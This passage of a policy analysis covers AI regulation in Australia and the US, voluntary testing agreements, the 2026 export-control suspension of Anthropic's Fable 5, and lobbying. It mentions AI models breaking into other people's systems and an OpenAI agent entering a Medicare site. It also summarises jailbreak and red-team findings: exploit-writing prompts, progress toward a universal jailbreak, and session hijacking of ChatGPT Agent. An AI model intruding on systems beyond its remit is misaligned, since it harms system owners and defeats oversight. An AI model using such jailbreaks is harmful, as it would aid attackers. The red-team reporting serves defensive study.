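Australia has slightly better data, but only from before the standard could have had an effect. In a government-backed survey published with it in 2024, 78% of businesses believed they were using AI safely and responsibly, but the researchers judged that only 29% were. This suggests that a company's claim to follow the standard would be weak evidence that it does. Organisations did not have to register when they adopted the standard, so researchers who want to measure its effect have no list of users. They also have only about 13 months to study, because the government replaced the standard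 in October 2025 with shorter guidance built around six practices.

### The case for waiting

Canada's proposed Act is the best argument that these governments were right not to legislate early. Its drafters wrote it before ChatGPT was released, and the minister had to propose rewriting large parts within 18 months. If Parliament had passed the original text, companies might have spent years complying with definitions that fitted the technology badly. The EU did legislate and has already had to postpone part of its law.

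Existing law also covers a good deal. A bank that uses a biased lending model can break discrimination law whether or not a country has an AI Act, and a financial regulator probably understands lending better than a new AI regulator would. British ministers call relying on existing laws and regulators a "context-based approach". It works less well for a risk that starts in the model itself, before any bank or hospital uses it. In the blog post *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, oliritchie accepts the approach for some uses but also wants compulsory testing of the underlying models.

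Countries without a general AI law may also benefit from foreign ones. The same few companies must obey the EU and California, and if they improve their safeguards for every customer, British and Australian users gain without their governments paying for enforcement. But foreign laws protect these users only incidentally. California's reporting law was in force when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare site, yet the Australian government did not learn of the incident until September.

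The rules Australia dropped in 2025 probably would not have prevented that breach, because OpenAI was running an internal test and the compulsory guardrails mainly covered systems that companies supply or use. Emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that officials in Canberra also contributed to the delay. A narrow duty to report such incidents would have been more useful than a broad AI Act and would have depended much less on predicting how the technology would develop.

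## Why does the US federal government still rely on voluntary testing?

Most of the models that worry British and Australian officials come from American companies, and no US federal law requires those companies to have their models tested before release. Federal officials test many of the models anyway, under voluntary agreements with the companies. The government had a compulsory reporting rule for a little over a year, and in June 2026 it used export law to force a model off the market.

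| Date | Federal step | What it asks of developers | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Executive order | Report on the training and testing of the largest models | Yes, until January 2025 |
| August 2024 | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Give government testers access to models | No |
| May 2026 | Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | The same | No |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive order | Offer early access to models with strong hacking ability | No |
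| 12 June 2026 | Export-control letter to Anthropic | Keep foreign nationals from using two models | Yes, until 30 June |
| 29 September 2026 | Accord with six companies | Set up controls, outside audits and board oversight | No |
| Not passed | Draft Great American AI Act | Disclose safety practices and accept audits | It would be |

### From reporting duties to agreements

President Biden signed his executive order on AI three months after the first White House commitments. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about it, explain how they protected the weights and hand over their red-teaming results. The order gave officials no power to block a model because of those results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department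 proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but never finalized it.

President Trump ended the duty to report when he revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now marks the order as defunct.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release. The institute kept testing after the new administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, and both companies signed updated agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Many people had expected the renamed institute to turn from safety to speeding up AI.

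On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic's Mythos model was probably a major reason for the timing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the administration's change of course to April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House also pressed Meta to join the reviews in June.

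NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that companies often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do without them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements" but does not specify what CAISI may do if it finds a danger.

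### What the tests have changed

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on advanced models that companies had not released. Few of the results are public. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In the second, o1 solved 45% of a set of public hacking challenges, compared with 35% for the best comparison model.

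Since then CAISI's best-known publications have been about Chinese models. It reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models. In 2026 it assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI can publish freely about a model that anyone can download, but it sees unreleased American models in confidence. The unit also has a promotional role. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page under the unit's newest name, lists among its tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. A reader might reasonably want to see its findings on American models before relying on them.

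Companies have described a few changes they made in response to government tests. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have taken over the session by combining them with a technique for hijacking the model, an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that American and British government testers had found ways to get past its classifiers, one of which led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

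These fixes changed products, so the agreements reach the third of the four levels of outcome, changed practice. But a company would want to make such repairs as soon as it knew about the flaw. There seems to be no public case in which CAISI's findings alone led a company to cancel a release or delay it for long. Few of the more than 40 evaluations have been published, so outsiders cannot tell whether the models were safe enough, companies fixed problems quietly, or companies went ahead despite a warning.

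### The order of 2 June 2026

Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed signing an order on frontier models in May, having already invited AI executives, and that Trump signed an almost identical version on 2 June. That order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives the central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and code-breaking.

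The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of hacking ability. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These partners are meant to include operators of critical infrastructure that could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems. The public launch may come weeks after this first limited release.

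A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not meet the definition unless it was also good at hacking. CAISI still covers biological and chemical risks in its own unclassified tests, but the order gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consultative role. The scheme also focuses on release, so it could miss incidents during internal work, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This suits an administration that has criticised AI regulation since it took office. It also reflects a legal limit, because a president generally needs authority from Congress to make companies get permission before they sell a product. Biden's order did not create a licensing requirement either.

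The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients that the voluntary scheme could become mandatory in practice. If most large developers take part, one that stays out may face informal pressure, and a court or customer may treat participation as part of ordinary care. The firm also pointed out that companies may not know in advance whether a model meets a classified threshold, and that nobody outside government could comment on the criteria. A public consultation could have covered how long reviews last, who qualifies as a partner and what happens when the two sides disagree, though probably not the secret tests themselves.

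### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

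Three days later, Anthropic was ordered by letter to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that the letter came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Export law could apply to users in California because it treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as a "deemed export", even within the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

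Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company thought officials were worried about a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It argued that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt" new releases.

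The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models the company tested on the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it. If so, the researchers' technique gave attackers no ability they couldn't already get from other models.

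Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down, and Britain's testers were less reassuring about the safeguards. The company wrote on 12 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Three days earlier Xander Davies, who leads the British institute's red team, had posted that his group had made "substantial progress" towards one, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group found a jailbreak for single questions within hours and, after two more days, one that sometimes worked for several steps of a hacking task. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic's alone would have left readers too confident in the safeguards. It is unclear whether the British findings influenced Commerce.

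The government did not publish the letter, so its case is harder to assess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* had to rely on Anthropic's description of the letter. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from notice and comment and from the usual route for challenging an agency in court, so Commerce could act in an afternoon without explaining its decision.

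### How the suspension ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often, and these go to an older model instead. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, after almost three weeks.

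In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and that exporting the models no longer required a licence. In another, quoted by GovCon Wire, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier the president had signed an order disclaiming any preclearance. The two do not formally conflict, because the disclaimer covers only its own section of the order and Commerce was using a different law. But for a company waiting for permission to sell its product, the export controls would have had much the same effect as preclearance.

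The approval came with conditions. According to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic published four commitments of its own on the same day:

- to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- to report serious jailbreaks quickly
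- to set aside staff and computing power for joint research
- to work towards a shared industry standard

Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating how serious a jailbreak is, based on what an attacker gains, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. All of this is voluntary in that no statute requires it. But Anthropic made the promises while the government was deciding whether the company could sell its best model, so it was under much more pressure than the White House applied in 2023.

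Export control is still a clumsy substitute for a safety law. It deals with foreign access, so a company that could verify nationality could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. It can't require a developer to run a test or report an incident, and it would do little about an open model once people had downloaded the weights. Government testers had examined Fable before launch, but officials learned of the problem from another company.

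### GPT-5.6 and the question of consent

OpenAI had a model ready while Anthropic's were still offline. Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told officials who they were. The wider launch followed in July.

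This is the clearest case of the government delaying a release without an order. Neither side pointed to a test result that justified the delay, and OpenAI said the model fell short of its own "Critical" threshold for hacking, so the case doesn't show that testing found a danger. The company agreed reluctantly, writing that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

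The Center for American Progress argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" if the administration punishes companies that refuse its requests and presses others to join. It sees the export controls as an implicit threat to every later frontier model. That seems right about the effect on other companies, but it describes Anthropic's case less exactly, because Anthropic had cooperated with testing and lost access to its market anyway. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's suspension, so the threat can't fully explain OpenAI's consent.

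Anthropic and its critics in government might agree on more than the episode suggests. The company accepts that officials should be able to block an unsafe release but wants them to do it under a statute, through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. A developer would then know the standard beforehand and be able to appeal.

### The framework and the September accord

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they met the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month a coalition asked the administration to release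 it, writing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that members of Congress needed it to draft their own rules.

No public version seems to have appeared by early December, so outsiders can't tell how many companies use the framework or whether the NSA has designated any model. In October the Federation of American Scientists was still proposing ways to strengthen the order in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), and objected to accepting AI on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify. There are sound reasons to keep hacking benchmarks secret, since publishing the tests could help attackers and developers who want to train their models to pass them, but those reasons don't apply to the procedure.

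Trump added another voluntary agreement on 29 September, when he and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that, under the accord, companies should monitor their frontier models during training and deployment, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check the controls, and report to an independent committee of the board. They should also make sure that their models do not break into other people's systems, which several signatories' models had recently done.

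The accord goes further than the June order by covering training as well as release. It also includes the outside audits that legislators in California and New York had dropped from their bills. But it creates no legal duty, and Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The text says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is why CAISI has a new name.

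### The Great American AI Act

Congress could give the government a clearer power than export control. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has drafted a bill that would partly do this, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. It would require large developers to be open about their safety practices, subject them to audits by "independent verification organizations" and protect whistleblowers. It would also preempt state laws on model development for three years, probably including much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

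The draft also has a section on CAISI. A firm basis in statute would matter for the unit, which has had three names since 2023. Axios reported that one of its directors, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, was out after four days. An administration can now redirect the unit whenever its priorities change, as presidents of both parties have done with federal AI policy generally.

Supporters of preemption want one national standard. A developer trains a model once and sells it in every state, so conflicting rules on training could force it to follow the strictest state's rules or build separate versions. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge that state attorneys general lack and that is needed to judge some hacking and weapons risks. In December 2025, an order directed agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House made a single standard central to its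 recommendations to Congress.

Critics object that the states have written the only enforceable American rules aimed at frontier safety, and that Congress might remove these without adequately replacing them. They won this argument in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws from a budget bill. That ban offered almost nothing in return, whereas Obernolte's draft would replace the state duties with federal ones, and its audit requirements go further than either state law.

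The value of the exchange depends on who picks the auditors, what they may see and whether a federal agency has the staff to act on their findings. If enforcement proved weak, states could not step in until the preemption ended. Three years is short for a federal statute but long in an industry where OpenAI went from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6 between February and September 2026. There would also be disputes over what counts as "model development", since a state rule about what a chatbot may say to a child can require a company to change how it trains the model.

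Obernolte released the text as a discussion draft, an early version meant to get comments before a member introduces a formal bill. Congress had not passed it, or any other general law on frontier models, by early December 2026. For now, a company that declines to share a model with CAISI or the NSA breaks no federal law, but after June it has to consider what the Commerce Department might do.

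## Do voluntary steps delay binding rules or prepare them?

More than three years after companies first made promises about AI to the White House, Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Critics suspect the promises delayed a law by making it look less urgent. Defenders think companies and officials needed the practice before anyone could write a workable law.

### How a pledge can forestall a law

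The standard economic model of forestalling comes from Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In the model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to spend the time and money needed to organise a campaign for a law. If they do, both sides lobby and the government sets a rule. Companies therefore have a reason to clean up just enough that consumers no longer find a campaign worthwhile.

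In this model, a pledge that prevents a law leaves both consumers and companies better off. Consumers forgo fighting for a law only if the pledge leaves them at least as well off as the fight would, companies volunteer only if the pledge costs them less than the law would, and neither side has to pay for a fight. The economists also found that companies cut toxic releases when the threat of regulation grew, which they measured by membership of conservation groups.

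The good outcome requires that consumers know what companies have done and that companies can't undo it later. A factory that has installed a filter meets both conditions fairly well, but an AI company that has published a safety framework meets neither, because outsiders can't see most of what the company does and the company can rewrite the framework.

An example with invented numbers shows how the public can lose. Suppose a law has a 60% chance of passing, and would cost an industry 100 and be worth 200 to the public. The industry can sign a pledge that costs 10 to carry out and lowers the law's chance of passing to 40%.

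| | No pledge | Pledge kept | Pledge signed and ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the law | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Expected cost to industry | 60 | 40 + 10 = 50 | 40 |
| Expected benefit to the public | 120 | 80 + the value of the pledge | 80 |

The pledge cuts the industry's expected cost from the law by 20 and costs 10, so the industry signs. The public loses 40 in expected benefit from the law, so it gains overall only if the pledge is worth more than 40. The pledge would therefore have to deliver more than 4 to the public for every 1 it costs industry, more than twice the law's ratio of 2 to 1. It might, if it covers the cheapest and most useful precautions or takes effect years before a law could.

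The industry does best if it signs a pledge and then does nothing, provided nobody notices. The same is true of a single company. If ten equal companies share these costs, one that keeps the pledge expects to pay 5, compared with 4 for one that ignores it while the others comply. Outside checks such as METR's list of published frameworks matter because the chance of a law may go back up once the public sees that a pledge is empty.

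The example depends on a pledge making a law less likely, and there is some experimental support for this. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the American Political Science Review, reports that fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined, and nearly all the leading American developers joined the White House pledge. But officials who feel less need for a rule in an experiment may still vote for one after a scandal.

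### How a pledge can prepare a law

A pledge can also make a law easier to write. Regulators learn what companies can do and roughly what it costs, and legislators get a document to copy. California's legislators could draw on safety frameworks that several companies had been publishing for two years.

Political scientists who study such agreements pay close attention to the "shadow of hierarchy", the expectation that a government will legislate if an industry does too little by itself. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) examined environmental self-regulation in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once the companies had averted legislation, the threat faded and they carried out their promises under weak control. The two industries then performed differently because their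 market incentives differed.

If a pledge removes the threat of a law, it also removes a main reason to keep the pledge. Officials can avoid this by keeping a credible bill ready, but even a credible threat can backfire. In European intermodal freight transport, a sudden threat of legislation hindered the industry's self-regulation.

AI companies' behaviour has roughly followed the threat of regulation. The leading developers weakened their pause commitments while Washington was hostile to regulation, and Anthropic offered new commitments during the Fable suspension in June 2026. This pattern is suggestive at most, because competition between developers could explain the weaker pause commitments equally well.

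### Checking both accounts against the AI cases

| | If pledges forestall laws | If pledges prepare laws |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Companies sign when a law looks likely, and it then comes late or never | A law on the same subject follows within a few years |
| Content | Any law asks for little more than the pledge | The law takes over the pledge and adds checks and penalties |
| Lobbying | Signatories oppose bills that would make their promises binding | Signatories support such bills, or at least accept them |

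The timing differs by country:

- **United States:** no federal law followed the 2023 pledge, but Congress was already divided when the companies signed.
- **California and New York:** both states legislated about two years after the first frameworks.
- **European Union:** the Commission had proposed its law before the main pledges existed.
- **Canada:** the voluntary code was a stopgap for an Act that then lapsed.
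- **Britain:** ministers never published their bill, and American policy is a likelier reason than the Seoul commitments.
- **Australia:** the government dropped its compulsory guardrails 15 months after issuing a nearly identical voluntary standard.
- **China:** regulators issued binding rules before companies made their safety commitments.

Australia looks most like a case where voluntary steps forestalled binding rules, but its ministers argued that existing law was enough and did not rely on the voluntary standard. There is no good evidence in any of these cases that a government gave up a law mainly because companies had signed a voluntary agreement. President Trump came closest to that reasoning when he announced the September 2026 accord, though its text leaves room for a later law.

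The content of the laws is harder to use as a test. California and New York adopted the companies' frameworks and added penalties, which fits the view that pledges prepare laws. They also dropped outside audits, which most companies had never firmly promised, and this fits the view that existing practice had become a ceiling on what laws require. The first California bill counts somewhat against that second view, since legislators passed it when several companies already had frameworks, and Newsom did not treat the frameworks as a substitute when he vetoed it.

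Lobbying does little to show whether voluntary steps delay binding rules or prepare them, because companies that had signed the same pledges lobbied differently. Meta lobbied against California's first bill, Anthropic endorsed the second, and OpenAI changed its position on the second. Evidently, one company can use a pledge to resist binding rules while another treats the same pledge as an early version of them.

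### Ethics washing and regulatory capture

Critics who doubt the companies' sincerity often speak of "ethics washing", the charge Metzinger made against the EU's guidelines in 2019. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius et al., 2026) defines it as posing as a guardian of ethics, transparency or safety without meaningful action. The company in the example above that signs and does nothing fits this definition. But a company can keep every promise it made and still help to prevent a better law, so sincerity matters less to whether voluntary steps forestall binding rules than critics sometimes suppose.

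Regulatory capture is a broader charge. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, use the term for a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. Both conditions are necessary, so a law that industry helped to write isn't capture if it doesn't harm the public interest.

They interviewed 17 sets of AI policy experts in January and February 2024, mostly in the United States, and contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked which channels of influence mattered most:

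| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Lobbying and other advocacy | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| Social or technical status | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |

One think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy and the White House commitments had in effect set the agenda for regulation. This supports both the view that voluntary steps prepare binding rules and the view that they delay them, because a regulator who starts from a company's document has a useful draft but may also stop looking for alternatives. The researchers add that self-regulation is often beneficial.

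Most interviewees did not think that industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly about weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed using policy to affect competition, although public debate has often focused on the danger that large companies will support heavy regulation to keep out small ones. One of the three said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Another interviewee, a former congressional staffer, suggested that a large company may want its existing practices written into law so that rivals have to bear the same costs.

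These are the impressions of a small group chosen partly through personal contacts, and they predate all the American state laws. Birhane and colleagues instead listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to bribery, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. They want the public to treat capture as an emergency.

The count can't support a strong conclusion. Researchers had collected 25 of the 100 articles because they concerned the subject, and the list includes alleged breaches of copyright and privacy law, which many people would not call capture. Before discussing their differences, each article's two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The researchers say they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs. Their figures show which tactics journalists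 report but can't show whether a tactic changed a rule.

The best reply to the critics is that regulators need information that companies hold. Only the developer can say how it tests an unreleased model or how much computing power its monitoring uses. Wei and colleagues accept that this makes some industry participation unavoidable and desirable. The former staffer they cite described a hearing at which experts from a cryptocurrency exchange mixed useful information with points that suited their employer. Officials without expertise can't easily separate the two, so the researchers recommend building technical knowledge in government and civil society and funding it independently of industry.

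Some writers argue against regulation because they fear capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers rushing to protect the public will seek advice from dominant companies with their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have seldom lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, but that doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens could sway a central regulator. These concerns are good reasons to design a regulator carefully, but they apply at least as strongly to voluntary commitments, which companies negotiate with officials in private and often draft themselves.

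### What the companies spend on lobbying

Lobbying by AI developers has grown quickly since the first pledges. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the American watchdog group POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

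The table lists some companies' lobbying alongside their promises. The figures for the first half of the year come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report. Meta's come from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2026 | Voluntary promises | Position on binding rules |
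|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $3.53 million, January to June | White House, Seoul, EU code | Backed California's SB 53 |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million, January to June | White House, Seoul, EU code | Sought federal preemption in 2025; opposed SB 53, then asked for a stronger version |
| Microsoft | About $5 million, January to June | White House, Seoul, EU code | Preferred rules that vary with the risk of each use |
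| Meta | $5.9 million, July to September | White House and Seoul; refused the EU code | Lobbied against SB 1047 |

Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its own, while Microsoft and Google, which spent about $6.5 million, stayed close to their usual level. The totals don't show what a company lobbied for. Anthropic spent more than OpenAI and generally wants stricter rules. Both also have business in Washington that has little to do with safety law, such as data centres and government contracts. Wei and colleagues cite reports that companies which support regulation in public are often much less supportive in private, and quarterly spending figures can't confirm or refute those reports.

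### Two networks in the 2026 elections

Only four of the experts interviewed in early 2024 named donations as an important channel of influence, though another expected them to become one. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network began with about $100 million, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors.

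Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes its aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its advocacy group, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026).

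Anthropic eventually gave half that sum, donating $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) explained the first gift by saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards and that few organised efforts existed on the other side. It denied acting for its own benefit, arguing that the rules it favours would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself and exempt smaller developers. By July, Anthropic was arguing that transparency alone was "insufficient" and that governments should be able to slow or block a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe.

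Anthropic says that neither donation may be used to influence the election of any candidate, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the February gift as going to a group that backs candidates. Both descriptions can be accurate, because if Anthropic pays for a group's public education, the group can spend more of its other money on campaigns. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network.

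Critics doubt Anthropic's motives. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused the company of trying to bring in AI regulation through Democratic states. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, as saying that a company benefits from regulation "because it hinders your competitors". SB 53 is a poor example of this because its heaviest duties fall only on large developers. A power to block dangerous models could help Anthropic more, if the company found the required tests easier to pass than its large rivals did.

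The two networks spent most heavily on a Democratic congressional primary in New York City, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge puts the combined total at $21.3 million. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

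This contest is the best evidence that people close to a signatory company worked against binding rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to fund a campaign against a legislator who had made it compulsory to have safety frameworks like OpenAI's. But he gave the money personally, and OpenAI's position on state law changed during the year. In the autumn he told staff that he had no plans to make a second $25 million donation, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

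The networks were more cautious in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and the campaign-finance experts he interviewed thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Across the cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her.

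He may be judging too early. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, so their views on AI regulation probably don't explain the defeats. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where a donor can do little to change the result but may earn some goodwill from the winner. That goodwill would matter most if the new Congress votes on preempting state AI laws.
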